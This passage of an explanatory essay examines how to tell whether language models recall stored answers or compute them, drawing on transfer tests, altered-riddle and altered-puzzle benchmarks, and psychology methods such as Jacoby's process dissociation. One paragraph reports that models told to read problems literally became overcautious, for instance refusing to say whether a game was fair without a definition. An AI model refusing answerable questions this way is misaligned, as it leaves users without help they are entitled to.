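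It is harder to say which papers the model relied on. Victor Wang thinks its chain of thought probably shows that it used work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood notes that the model's paper does not properly cite closely related work. She says mathematicians would assume that a human author had not known that work, but they can't assume this of a model. Timothy Gowers suspects that a fairly short series of hints would have led an expert to the proof, because many of the ideas were already in the literature.

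The model combined procedures in a new way, and it probably recalled some of them. Alon and colleagues found that a stronger published theorem would have made part of its argument easier, so the model did not simply combine the best available results.

In July 2026, a counterexample that is easy to check disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was about polynomial maps for which the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere. Such a map can be reversed near any point, and the conjecture was that it can also be reversed as a whole. The counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, is a map in three variables whose determinant is always −2. Terence Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed as a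 whole.

The conjecture was so well known that a published counterexample this short would almost certainly have been noticed. According to *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), Claude was asked a couple of days after the discovery what mathematicians had believed before it, and replied that nobody had found a counterexample. We would expect this reply if the result was not in its training data, although a model may also fail to produce something it has stored.

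Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, because well over a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel. Mathematicians have since explained the map with classical algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different roots can be factored like this in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to one. The model may have used this algebra, but the map doesn't show how anyone found it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. There is better evidence of what a model did for the unit distance proof, because OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought.

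### When novelty is in doubt

This kind of evidence depends on nobody having found the answer before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of them, soon pointed out that the model had found existing solutions. His database listed the problems as open only because he did not know of any. The unit distance problem is a much safer case, because specialists had worked on it for decades and Bloom was one of the nine mathematicians who examined the proof.

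## Does the ability survive when the problem is changed?

Few problems are as reliably new as the unit distance problem was, but researchers can make new problems by changing old ones. In a transfer test, they compare a model's accuracy on problems it may have seen with its accuracy on changed versions it has probably not seen. A model that recalls stored answers should do much worse on the changed versions, because those answers no longer fit. A model that computes its answers should do about equally well on both, if the changes have not made the problems harder.

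Psychologists used the same comparison with people. Logan's participants could still count when they moved to unpractised letters. Similarly, if a model has stored the answers to a test but can also work them out, its accuracy may hardly fall when the problems change.

### Four kinds of change

GSM8K is a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

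Rewording the problem does not change its answer, 624. A model that still answers correctly does not depend on the exact wording, but it may have recognized the problem and recalled the answer or the whole solution.

If the letters instead have five pages and go to three friends, James writes 5 × 3 × 2 × 52 = 1,560 pages. A model that gets this right did not recall the original answer, 624, or recite the old solution word for word. It may still have used a practised template, such as multiplying all the numbers together and then by 52, but that counts as computation under the working test.

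The template can give the wrong answer when the problem's structure changes. Suppose James stops writing to one of the two friends after half a year. He writes 312 pages to one friend and 156 to the other, or 468 in all. A model that answers 468 did more than multiply all the numbers together, though it may also have been trained on problems of this kind.

Researchers can also change the rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where a column carries at 9 instead of 10. A correct answer in base 9 shows that the model did not simply apply the base 10 procedure. But its training may have included base 9 addition, or it may have converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted the sum back.

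None of these changes can establish that a model combined procedures in a new way, because that depends on which procedures it already knew.

### Addition in another base

The best-known test with changed rules is in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023). They gave four models eleven tasks, each under the usual rules and under altered ones. In chess, for example, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops.

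A model might fail only because it has misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added a comprehension check. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time. When told to think step by step, it solved 98.2% of 1,000 two-digit addition problems in base 10, but only 38.6% in base 9.

GPT-4 got 74.0% right in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11, even though base 16 needs six extra digits, written A to F, and base 11 needs only one. Practice explains this better than difficulty alone, since programmers often use base 16 and hardly anyone uses base 11.

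GPT-4 probably computed its four-digit sums in base 10 rather than recalling them, using a procedure it had practised much more in that base. Wu and colleagues see a sign of memorization in how slowly its base 10 scores fell as the numbers got longer. From two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. However, base 10 has 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, compared with 8,100 pairs of two-digit ones, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have stored most of the four-digit sums.

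Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt also helped, raising GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 to 88.4%. Those examples could not supply the answers to 1,000 other sums, so they must have helped the model carry out a procedure. Its earlier failures therefore do not show that it could only recall answers.

Later models do better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini solved every problem in every number base tested.

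Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, ran a larger test on eight reasoning models with 1.5 to 120 billion weights. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. They solved every base 10 addition at least once. On average, they failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base 7 multiplication problems.

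The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base 7 additions right on its first attempt, but solved 98% of them within 32 attempts. It evidently had a procedure that sometimes worked, since guessing a three-digit sum would succeed much less often. Some failures may also have come from the length limit, because Liu and colleagues cut each response off at 10,240 tokens and responses to base 7 multiplications averaged 7,391.

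Models can pass such a test with a familiar method. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) quotes a model's response to the base 7 sum 66 + 50. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result to 146 in base 7. It computes the answer, but almost entirely through practised steps.

A model can even use recall to pass a changed version of a task. Wu and colleagues also asked models for a particular note of a famous tune, either in its usual key or in a different one. GPT-4 was right 64.3% of the time in the usual key and 44.9% in others. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, as musicians often do. The extra step could explain the lower score, and the correct answers would still depend on having stored the tune.

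### New versions of school problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. The writers produced 2,108 problems, but only 1,419 remained after a second person solved them independently. After further checks, the researchers chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because larger numbers are harder for models.

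Fourteen people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so the new ones were no harder for people and perhaps slightly easier.

Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, and for a model that gets 80% right, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 3 points between its scores on the two sets. Chance could therefore explain a drop of 1 or 2 points, but not a drop of 8. Models that gave the GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had memorized part of the set.

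Even so, the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k. It must have computed those answers, so at most a small part of its GSM8K score depended on having seen the test.

The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been better at keeping GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Among Mistral's models, only the largest showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

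*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) describes a less laborious way to make new problems. Researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Accuracy varied from one version of the set to another and was generally lower than on the original problems. But the score on the 100 originals has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, for a model that gets 90% right, and generating more versions doesn't reduce it.

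The drops were much larger, up to 65%, when the researchers added a remark irrelevant to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. They can't have recalled 185 from the original problem, because its answer was also 190. They had probably learned to use every number in a school problem, which is a fault in how they compute.

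### Small changes that call for a different answer

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ben says of himself and Ann, "We are both knaves." A knight could not say this, so Ben is a knave. His statement is false, so Ann must be a knight. If Ben says instead, "At least one of us is a knave," the answer reverses. A knave could not say this, because it would be true, so Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave.

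Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used such changes to calculate a memorization score:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model also solves after a small change. The score is the share of original puzzles solved, multiplied by one minus consistency. A model that solves 90% of the originals, and 60% of those again after the change, scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

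A model can score above zero without having memorized anything. If it solves any puzzle at random with probability p, its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time. An unreliable solver can therefore look like a model that has memorized a quarter of the puzzles, so researchers need to compare the score with the model's score on puzzles it has never seen.

Xie and colleagues trained models on some of the puzzles. The models solved nearly all of these, but often failed when a puzzle was changed slightly. Yet the same training made them better at entirely new puzzles. They had learned both particular answers and a more general skill, so a high memorization score doesn't mean that a model cannot reason.

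*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates changes that leave the method intact from those that require a new one. For example, to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 14, a solver can rewrite it as (x − 3)² + 5, which gives 5. The same method works for x² − 8x + 14. But if the original problem also requires x to be at least 4, a solver who repeats the old method still answers 5, when the smallest value is now 6, at x = 4.

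Huang and colleagues wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of contest problems. The original method still solved one version but not the other. On the version that needed a new method, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and 13 for a Gemini reasoning model of the time. They concluded that models sometimes apply a learned method without checking that it fits. But problems that need a new method may be harder even for a solver who has never seen the originals.

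### Automata from textbooks and from scratch

The same doubt affects a study that reports some of the largest drops. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to build finite automata that accept exactly the strings that fit a description. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string.

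The researchers collected 90 problems from textbooks and university courses and made 180 new ones, 60 of them by hand. For each of the other 120, a program built a random automaton and derived an algebraic description of the strings it accepts. The model had to turn that description back into an automaton.

GPT-5.1 solved 84.2% of the published problems and 20.67% of the new ones. Grok 4.1's score fell from 89.5% to 59.12%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 85.0% to 29.33%. None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, so the researchers must have averaged several runs or left out some problems.

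Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks comes mainly from memorization. They illustrate this with two problems that they consider equally hard to reason through. The published problem requires the third-to-last letter to be an a, while the new one requires the fourth-to-last letter to be an a and adds that bb must never come before an a. All three models solved the published problem and failed the new one.

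However, the smallest automaton for the published problem has 8 states, and the smallest for the new one has 17, including a dead end for strings that have already broken the second rule. Shelat and colleagues class automatically generated problems with 13 or more states as hard, and 74 of the 180 new problems were hard. They do not report how a model without access to the published problems would do on either set. The results show that these models were poor at building large automata, but we can't tell how much memory contributed to their success on the published problems.

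### Right every time

Google's Humanity's First Exam tests whether current models are reliable on questions that most people find easy. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

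The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

A drop of this size can occur without a failure of transfer. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. The score falls as more answers have to be right, even if the variants are no harder for the model than the originals.

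Kelly and colleagues wrote the original problems for the test and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so memory of the originals is an unlikely explanation for the gap. About 73% of the wrong answers were on visual questions, which suggests that the models often failed to identify what was in the picture. The exam is good evidence that a single correct answer does not establish a dependable ability, even if the model computed it.

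### Other reasons for a drop

Changing a problem can make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) altered GSM8K problems in two ways. One version only required the solver to work out the result after a change, while the other first required using the original outcome to infer something hidden. GPT-4o got 93.1% of the first kind right and 68.6% of the second. Both sets were altered, so the extra step is a much better explanation for the gap than recall.

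A low score on altered problems is even harder to interpret without a baseline. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 out of 100 on open-ended questions about imaginary changes to the world, the best of six models. Without scores on equally demanding questions about the real world, we can't say whether the imaginary premises made the questions difficult.

The kind of error can help separate these explanations. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 422211 to the base 5 sum 411 + 421200. The correct answer is 422111, and the base 10 answer would have been 421611. The model carried correctly, so it was following the base 5 rule and slipped on one digit.

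People also do worse when a change affects the answer. In *FlowBench* (2026), they answered questions about how a scene would look after an object had moved. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer the same, but only 68.5% when it altered the answer. They had no stored answers to recall, but they often failed to update their picture of the scene. A model could fail in the same way.

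Wu and colleagues suspect that people could adapt to rules such as base 9 addition given enough time. If so, a fairer comparison would give people time to check their work and let models write as much as they need.

### Separating memory from difficulty

To find out how much of a drop comes from memory, researchers need to know how much harder the changed problems are for a model that has seen neither version. Suppose they take a set of problems, choose half at random to include in a model's training data, and write a changed version of every problem. They keep the changed versions out of the training data. The model might then get the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

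| | Original | Changed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| Not seen in training | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

A test using only the seen problems would find a drop of 16 points. But on problems the model has never seen, it also does 8 points worse on the changed versions than on the originals, so half of the drop comes from the changed versions being harder. The remaining 8 points are an advantage the model has only on the exact problems in its training data. It also does 2 points better on changed versions of seen problems than on changed versions of unseen ones, which would suggest that it learned a little about how to solve them.

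Testing a second model, known to have seen none of the problems, can show whether the two halves are equally hard and whether the change makes both harder by the same amount. Both are true if, for example, the model solves 60% of the originals and 52% of the changed versions in each half. This check is essential when researchers cannot choose the training data and have to compare a published test with a new one. They can then keep only the changed problems that the second model solves as often as the originals.

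Zhang and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K. Each scored about the same on the old and new problems. But these models solve so few problems of this kind that their scores would hardly differ even if one set were harder. A useful second model has to get a fair share of the problems right and a fair share wrong.

The design also needs many problems. With 200 in each of the four groups, the 8-point advantage in the example has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. If a model already gets nearly every unseen problem right, as the best models now do on school mathematics, recall cannot raise its score enough to detect.

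For the same reason, an advantage of 8 points does not mean that the model recalled only 8% of the answers. Suppose it would have solved 82% of the seen problems without any stored answers, which is the 80% for unseen problems plus the 2 points for what it learned about solving them. If it had stored a share r of the answers, spread evenly over easy and hard problems, its score would be

r + 0.82 × (1 − r) = 0.90

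which gives r ≈ 0.44. The model could have stored the answers to almost half of the problems, and for most of those it would have been right anyway.

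## What happens when a remembered answer conflicts with the correct one?

A model's errors on changed problems can reveal more than its score. In an interference test, researchers change a well-known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, then check whether the model still gives that answer. A solver that had never seen the original problem would be unlikely to give it.

### Interference in people

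In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the letters in a word. They take longer to say "green" when the green letters spell "red" than when the letters spell "green". The usual explanation, as Balota (2026) writes in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, is that people read words faster than they name colours, so the wrong word interferes. People usually still say the right colour, and only the delay shows that the word came to mind. Logan cites Stroop effects as support for his assumption that paying attention to something is enough to call up whatever is associated with it.

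Sums have a similar effect. In *When it hurts to be misled*, Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) showed people equations such as 3 + 4 = 9 and asked them to ignore the answer shown and give the correct one. People took longer when the answer shown was false than when it was true or missing. In a 1986 experiment, Zbrodoff and Logan had found that people were slower to reject 3 + 4 = 12 than 3 + 4 = 11. People normally reject an answer faster if it is far from the correct one, or if it is even when it should be odd, so 12 should have been easier to reject than 11. They were probably slower because they had learned 3 × 4 = 12 and could not help recalling it.

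People also recall sums they don't need. In another experiment, participants saw two numbers and then a third, and only had to decide whether the third matched either of the first two. They were slower to reject the third number, and made more mistakes, when it was the sum of the first two.

The delay in rejecting 3 + 4 = 12 shows that people recalled 12, but not whether they recalled 7 or counted to it. This limitation matters less when a test uses an altered version of a famous puzzle, because the evaluator wants to know whether the solver has stored the original puzzle's answer. If that answer interferes with solving the altered version, the solver has probably stored it.

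### Keeping people busy

A second task can also help tell recall from calculation. Someone who counts through the alphabet while listening for a certain digit has to keep track of both, whereas recalling a stored answer takes a single step. Logan therefore expects the second task to interfere less as people practise and begin to remember answers instead of counting.

Shiffrin and Schneider found a related change in experiments that Balota describes. People searching a display for a target at first took longer when the display contained four items instead of two. After hundreds of trials with the same targets, the number of items made no difference. A smaller delay from extra work doesn't prove recall, though, because a well-practised procedure might also need less attention.

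The second task has to come during the test, because people who are distracted during practice have less to recall.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, which is enough for one each. This works because there are only three people: a grandfather, a father and a son. If they catch four fish instead and still get one each, there are four people.

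Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles in this way, changing a few words so that a literal answer would be correct. They gave the original and altered versions to nine models, ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses. The models had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used a thinking mode. Another model graded the responses, and its grades agreed well with those of a person who graded 240 of them.

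The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, whereas 100 adults did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). To find out which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original to complete, adapting a test that Wu, Zhang and colleagues had used on MATH-500. The table's last column gives the share of riddles that each model continued almost exactly.

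| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Continued almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
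| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Models that could continue more of the riddles also solved more of the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. When a model could reproduce one standard deviation more of a given riddle, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. That would lower a 50% chance of solving the altered version to 43%. A riddle that was merely easy should have been easy in both versions, so the opposite effects are good evidence that memory was involved.

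A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude solved 34.6%. Gemini must have detected the changes, or checked its answers against them, far more often.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. Fascendini and colleagues excluded responses from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen most of the originals. People solving a riddle for the first time will do worse on the original than models that remember it, and they have no remembered answer to mislead them on the altered version. A better comparison would use people who had learned the originals well. People also had unlimited time, while the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

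The researchers classed 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles as "inventive", meaning the model had looked for a trick. That category includes both the original riddle's answer and any new trick the model made up, so it doesn't show how many errors were recalled. Some recalled answers also didn't count as errors. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, but the grading still accepted the horse's name as an explanation.

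### Other altered puzzles

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a similar test in Chinese, RoR-Bench, with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. In one original problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. They meet after 300 / (60 + 70) ≈ 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

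Scores on the text problems fell by an average of 52 points across the 23 models. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and OpenAI's o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. Both are reasoning models, so a chain of thought did not prevent the drop. The models did worst on 32 altered problems that had no solution, such as using an inaccurate balance to find a ball of a different weight. R1 identified these problems as unsolvable only 3% of the time.

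Part of the drop comes from how Yan and colleagues chose the problems. They picked original problems that leading models already solved, and required a completely different approach for every altered version. The new approach may be harder in itself, as in MATH-Perturb. They also counted how often the models were wrong, not how often the models gave the old answer.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. To try to keep the reasoning the same, they changed details that affected the answer but not the structure. When a model gave an unexpected but logically valid answer, they reworded the puzzle to rule it out. The best of the 11 models solved nearly all the originals but did worse than people on the variants, and often repeated a stock solution that no longer fitted.

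In a third set of puzzles, the altered versions were much easier than the originals, so added difficulty cannot explain the errors. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One original starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all the chameleons can ever be the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some number theory. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer is obviously yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

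All ten models did better on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of them and 62.9% of the trivial versions. R1 solved 87.6% and 59.8%, and OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%.

Malek and colleagues also read the solutions to see where the errors came from. For 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. For 6 others, it reached the right answer but included material from the original solution. With the 15 purple chameleons, for example, it repeated the number-theory argument, found that the argument no longer ruled anything out, and answered yes without mentioning the simple pairing. Such leftover material reveals recall behind a correct answer, as a person's delay over 3 + 4 = 12 does. A remembered wrong answer can also make the right one settle at a later layer of the model, as Chicago does to Springfield when the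 model is asked for the capital of Illinois.

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models. The newest ones tested on any of the puzzles, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered without extended thinking, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best reasoning models of late 2026 would do.

### Three reasons for giving the old answer

Suppose a model reads that two fathers and two sons caught four fish, and still answers that they were a grandfather, a father and a son. It may have recalled the answer to the usual riddle, in which they catch three. It may tend to treat anything that sounds like a riddle as a trick. Or it may have registered the four, treated it as a typo for three, and answered the corrected question, which is often what a user would want. Only in the first case does a stored answer cause the model to miss the change.

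A direct instruction is the best control for the possibility that models mistake the alterations for typos. Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and to follow the wording literally. Scores on the altered text problems rose by about 5 points on average, and by 11 for o1, which still got only 41.0%. Assumed typos therefore seem to explain a small part of the errors, unless the models did not believe the instruction. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of "fair".

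To control for item recall, researchers can keep the logic of the altered puzzle and replace everything that identifies the original. Malek and colleagues did this for 64 of their trivial puzzles. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models tested did better on these versions than on the trivial puzzles that resembled the originals. The gains ranged from 5 points for o3 (75% to 80%) to 19 for GPT-4o (33% to 52%). Five points is about three puzzles, so the result for o3 alone could be chance, but the consistent direction suggests that the familiar wording was misleading the models. They had other problems too, since o1 still solved only 59% of the disguised versions.

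A disguised puzzle may also sound less like a riddle, so this control doesn't fully separate recall from the habit of looking for tricks. To separate the two, researchers would need new questions that sound like riddles but have no famous original and no trick. If a model invented tricks for these too, that would point to the habit, because there would be no old answer to recall.

The riddle experiment gives some indirect evidence against a general habit, which should affect all the altered riddles. The models did worse on the riddles whose originals they had memorized better. Recall would explain this, but the models may also have treated the changes as typos, which they could do only if they had memorized the originals. Fascendini and colleagues did not tell the models that the wording was exact, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

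On some problems, a model may compute the old answer rather than recall it. A model that answers 2.3 hours for the cars driving apart may have overlooked the direction and worked out 300 / 130. Changing the numbers as well would show which happened. If the cars start 400 kilometres apart and the model answers 3.1 hours, it has computed the answer without accounting for the direction.

### Estimating how much is recalled

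The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed a way to turn errors like these into estimates. He started from a finding about fame, which Balota describes. People read aloud 40 names of people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and the experimenters then told them so. Those who had been listening for digits while reading were later more likely to call these names famous than names they had not seen, while those who had read with full attention were less likely to. Presumably both groups found the names familiar, but only the full-attention group could remember having read them.

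Jacoby's process dissociation procedure compares a condition in which two processes lead to the same response with one in which they lead to opposite responses. *Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* describes a simple version. People study words in red or green, then see the words in white and say "old" only to those that had been green. For a green word, remembering the colour and merely finding the word familiar both lead to "old". For a red word, remembering the colour leads to "new", so "old" suggests familiarity alone. If R is the probability of remembering the colour and F the probability of finding the word familiar, then

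"old" to green words = R + F(1 − R)

"old" to red words = F(1 − R)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R. Dividing the second line by 1 − R gives F.

We can adapt this to models by replacing R with C, the probability that the model computes the answer, and F with M, the probability that it recalls the stored answer. (In Jacoby's work both processes were forms of memory, so only the mathematics carries over.) No published study appears to have applied the equations to language models in this way, and the following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model answers 95% of the original puzzles correctly and gives the old answer to 25% of the altered ones:

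correct on originals = C + M(1 − C) = 0.95

old answer on altered versions = M(1 − C) = 0.25

Then C = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and M = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83. The model computes the answer to 70% of the puzzles, and when computation fails, it recalls the stored answer about 83% of the time. Of every 95 correct answers on the originals, 25 depend on recall.

The procedure assumes that the two processes are independent, meaning that a model is as likely to have stored the answer to a puzzle it can solve by computation as to one it can't. This is doubtful, since the most famous puzzles may also be the ones models have practiced solving most. Psychologists have disputed the same assumption. Balota reports that Curran and Hintzman found correlated estimates of R and F, and that Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over people or words can create such correlations. In the example, dependence would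 not affect the estimate of C, which comes from subtraction alone. The figure of 0.83 would still hold for the 30% of puzzles where computation fails, but we couldn't infer from it how many of the others the model had stored.

The equations also assume that computation wins whenever the two answers conflict. Suppose that recall wins instead. The model then gives the old answer to an altered puzzle whenever it has one stored, so M = 0.25. On the originals it is correct if it recalls the answer, or if it doesn't but computes it:

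M + C(1 − M) = 0.25 + 0.75 × C = 0.95

This gives C ≈ 0.93. The same scores could therefore come from a model that can compute 70% of the answers or from one that can compute 93% but often gives a remembered answer instead. Either model would solve 70% of the altered puzzles, so accuracy on those puzzles can't distinguish them.

Disguised puzzles could show whether recall or computation determines the answer when the two conflict. With no stored answer to interfere, the model should solve 70% of them if computation always overrides recall, and 93% if recall always overrides computation. All nine models that Malek and colleagues tested did better when the puzzle was disguised, so recall probably sometimes overrides an answer that a model could have computed. If so, Jacoby's equations would underestimate what the models can compute.

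The altered puzzles must also be as hard to compute as the originals, which rules out the trivial puzzles and the riddles with no trick. Researchers must then measure and correct for how often a model that never saw the original gives the old answer anyway, for example because it misreads the problem. Psychologists make a similar correction in memory tests for people who say "old" to words they never studied.

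Researchers could check the estimates by changing one process at a time. In a version of the Stroop task, Lindsay and Jacoby forced people to answer quickly so that they would make enough errors to analyse. Making the colours harder to see changed only the estimate for colour naming. When most of the words conflicted with their colours, only the estimate for word reading changed, falling from 0.56 to 0.30. With a model, longer calculations should lower C but not M, and extra copies of the originals in the training data should raise M but not C.

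The change in word reading also has a rough parallel in models. Yan and colleagues showed o1 five altered problems with solutions before asking it another, and its score rose from 29.9% to 43.9%. Like people who expect a conflict, o1 may have relied less on the familiar answer. But the examples also showed it what kind of answer to give.

### Can a second task distract a model?

In Jacoby's experiments, dividing people's attention lowered the estimate of R but hardly affected F. If a second task interfered with a model's computation but not its recall, researchers could use it in the same way. It isn't clear what such a task would be. People have to hold a list of digits in mind, and they do mental arithmetic better when the problem stays in view, but a model has access to its whole input on every forward pass. If it writes a chain of thought, it can also finish one task before starting the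 next.

Several experiments resemble adding a load. Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often certain words occurred in a paragraph. With paragraphs of at least 150 words and five attempts at each problem, GPT-4o succeeded 100% of the time with one word to count, 50% with three and 30% with six. For o1, the success rates were 100%, 95% and 95%. But counting more words makes the task itself longer, so this is closer to adding more letters in alphabet arithmetic than to adding a second task.

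They also mixed 60 irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems. In the simplest version, this reduced R1's success rate from 75% to 50% and o1's from 50% to 45%. Irrelevant sentences are more like a distraction than a conflicting answer, but they could make it harder both to recognize a familiar problem and to solve a new one. All the problems were newly generated, so the experiment could not show whether recall would have held up better.

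*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model became worse at recognizing pairs of items when it had studied more pairs and when each item belonged to two pairs instead of one. People show the same effects. Both changes increase the load on memory, which makes recall harder, but a test for computation needs a load that doesn't affect recall.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) borrows the distinction between automatic processing, which resists interference, and controlled processing, which is easily disrupted. The experiments varied the amount of material between two appearances of the same item and measured how much the repetition still helped. Models trained only to predict text behaved differently from versions further trained to follow instructions, and in one family of models the difference grew with size. The material in between may interfere with the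 memory of the first appearance, but the model doesn't have to do a second task at the same time.

Limiting the chain of thought is a more promising approach, because computation needs the chain and recall may not. The comparable method for people is to set a response deadline. Balota notes that people's fast responses tend to reflect familiarity and their slower ones recollection. *The Illusion of Reasoning* exposed the gap between contaminated and clean questions by removing more and more of the chain.

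To give a model a real second task, researchers could ask for the sum of the answers to two problems and allow no written steps, so that it has to find both answers in the same forward pass. If the model had memorized one of the answers, it should do better than on two equally hard problems that were both new. The researchers would still need to know whether the two problems compete for the same parts of the network, and they couldn't tell this from the answers alone.

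## What do a model's internal mechanisms show about recall and computation?

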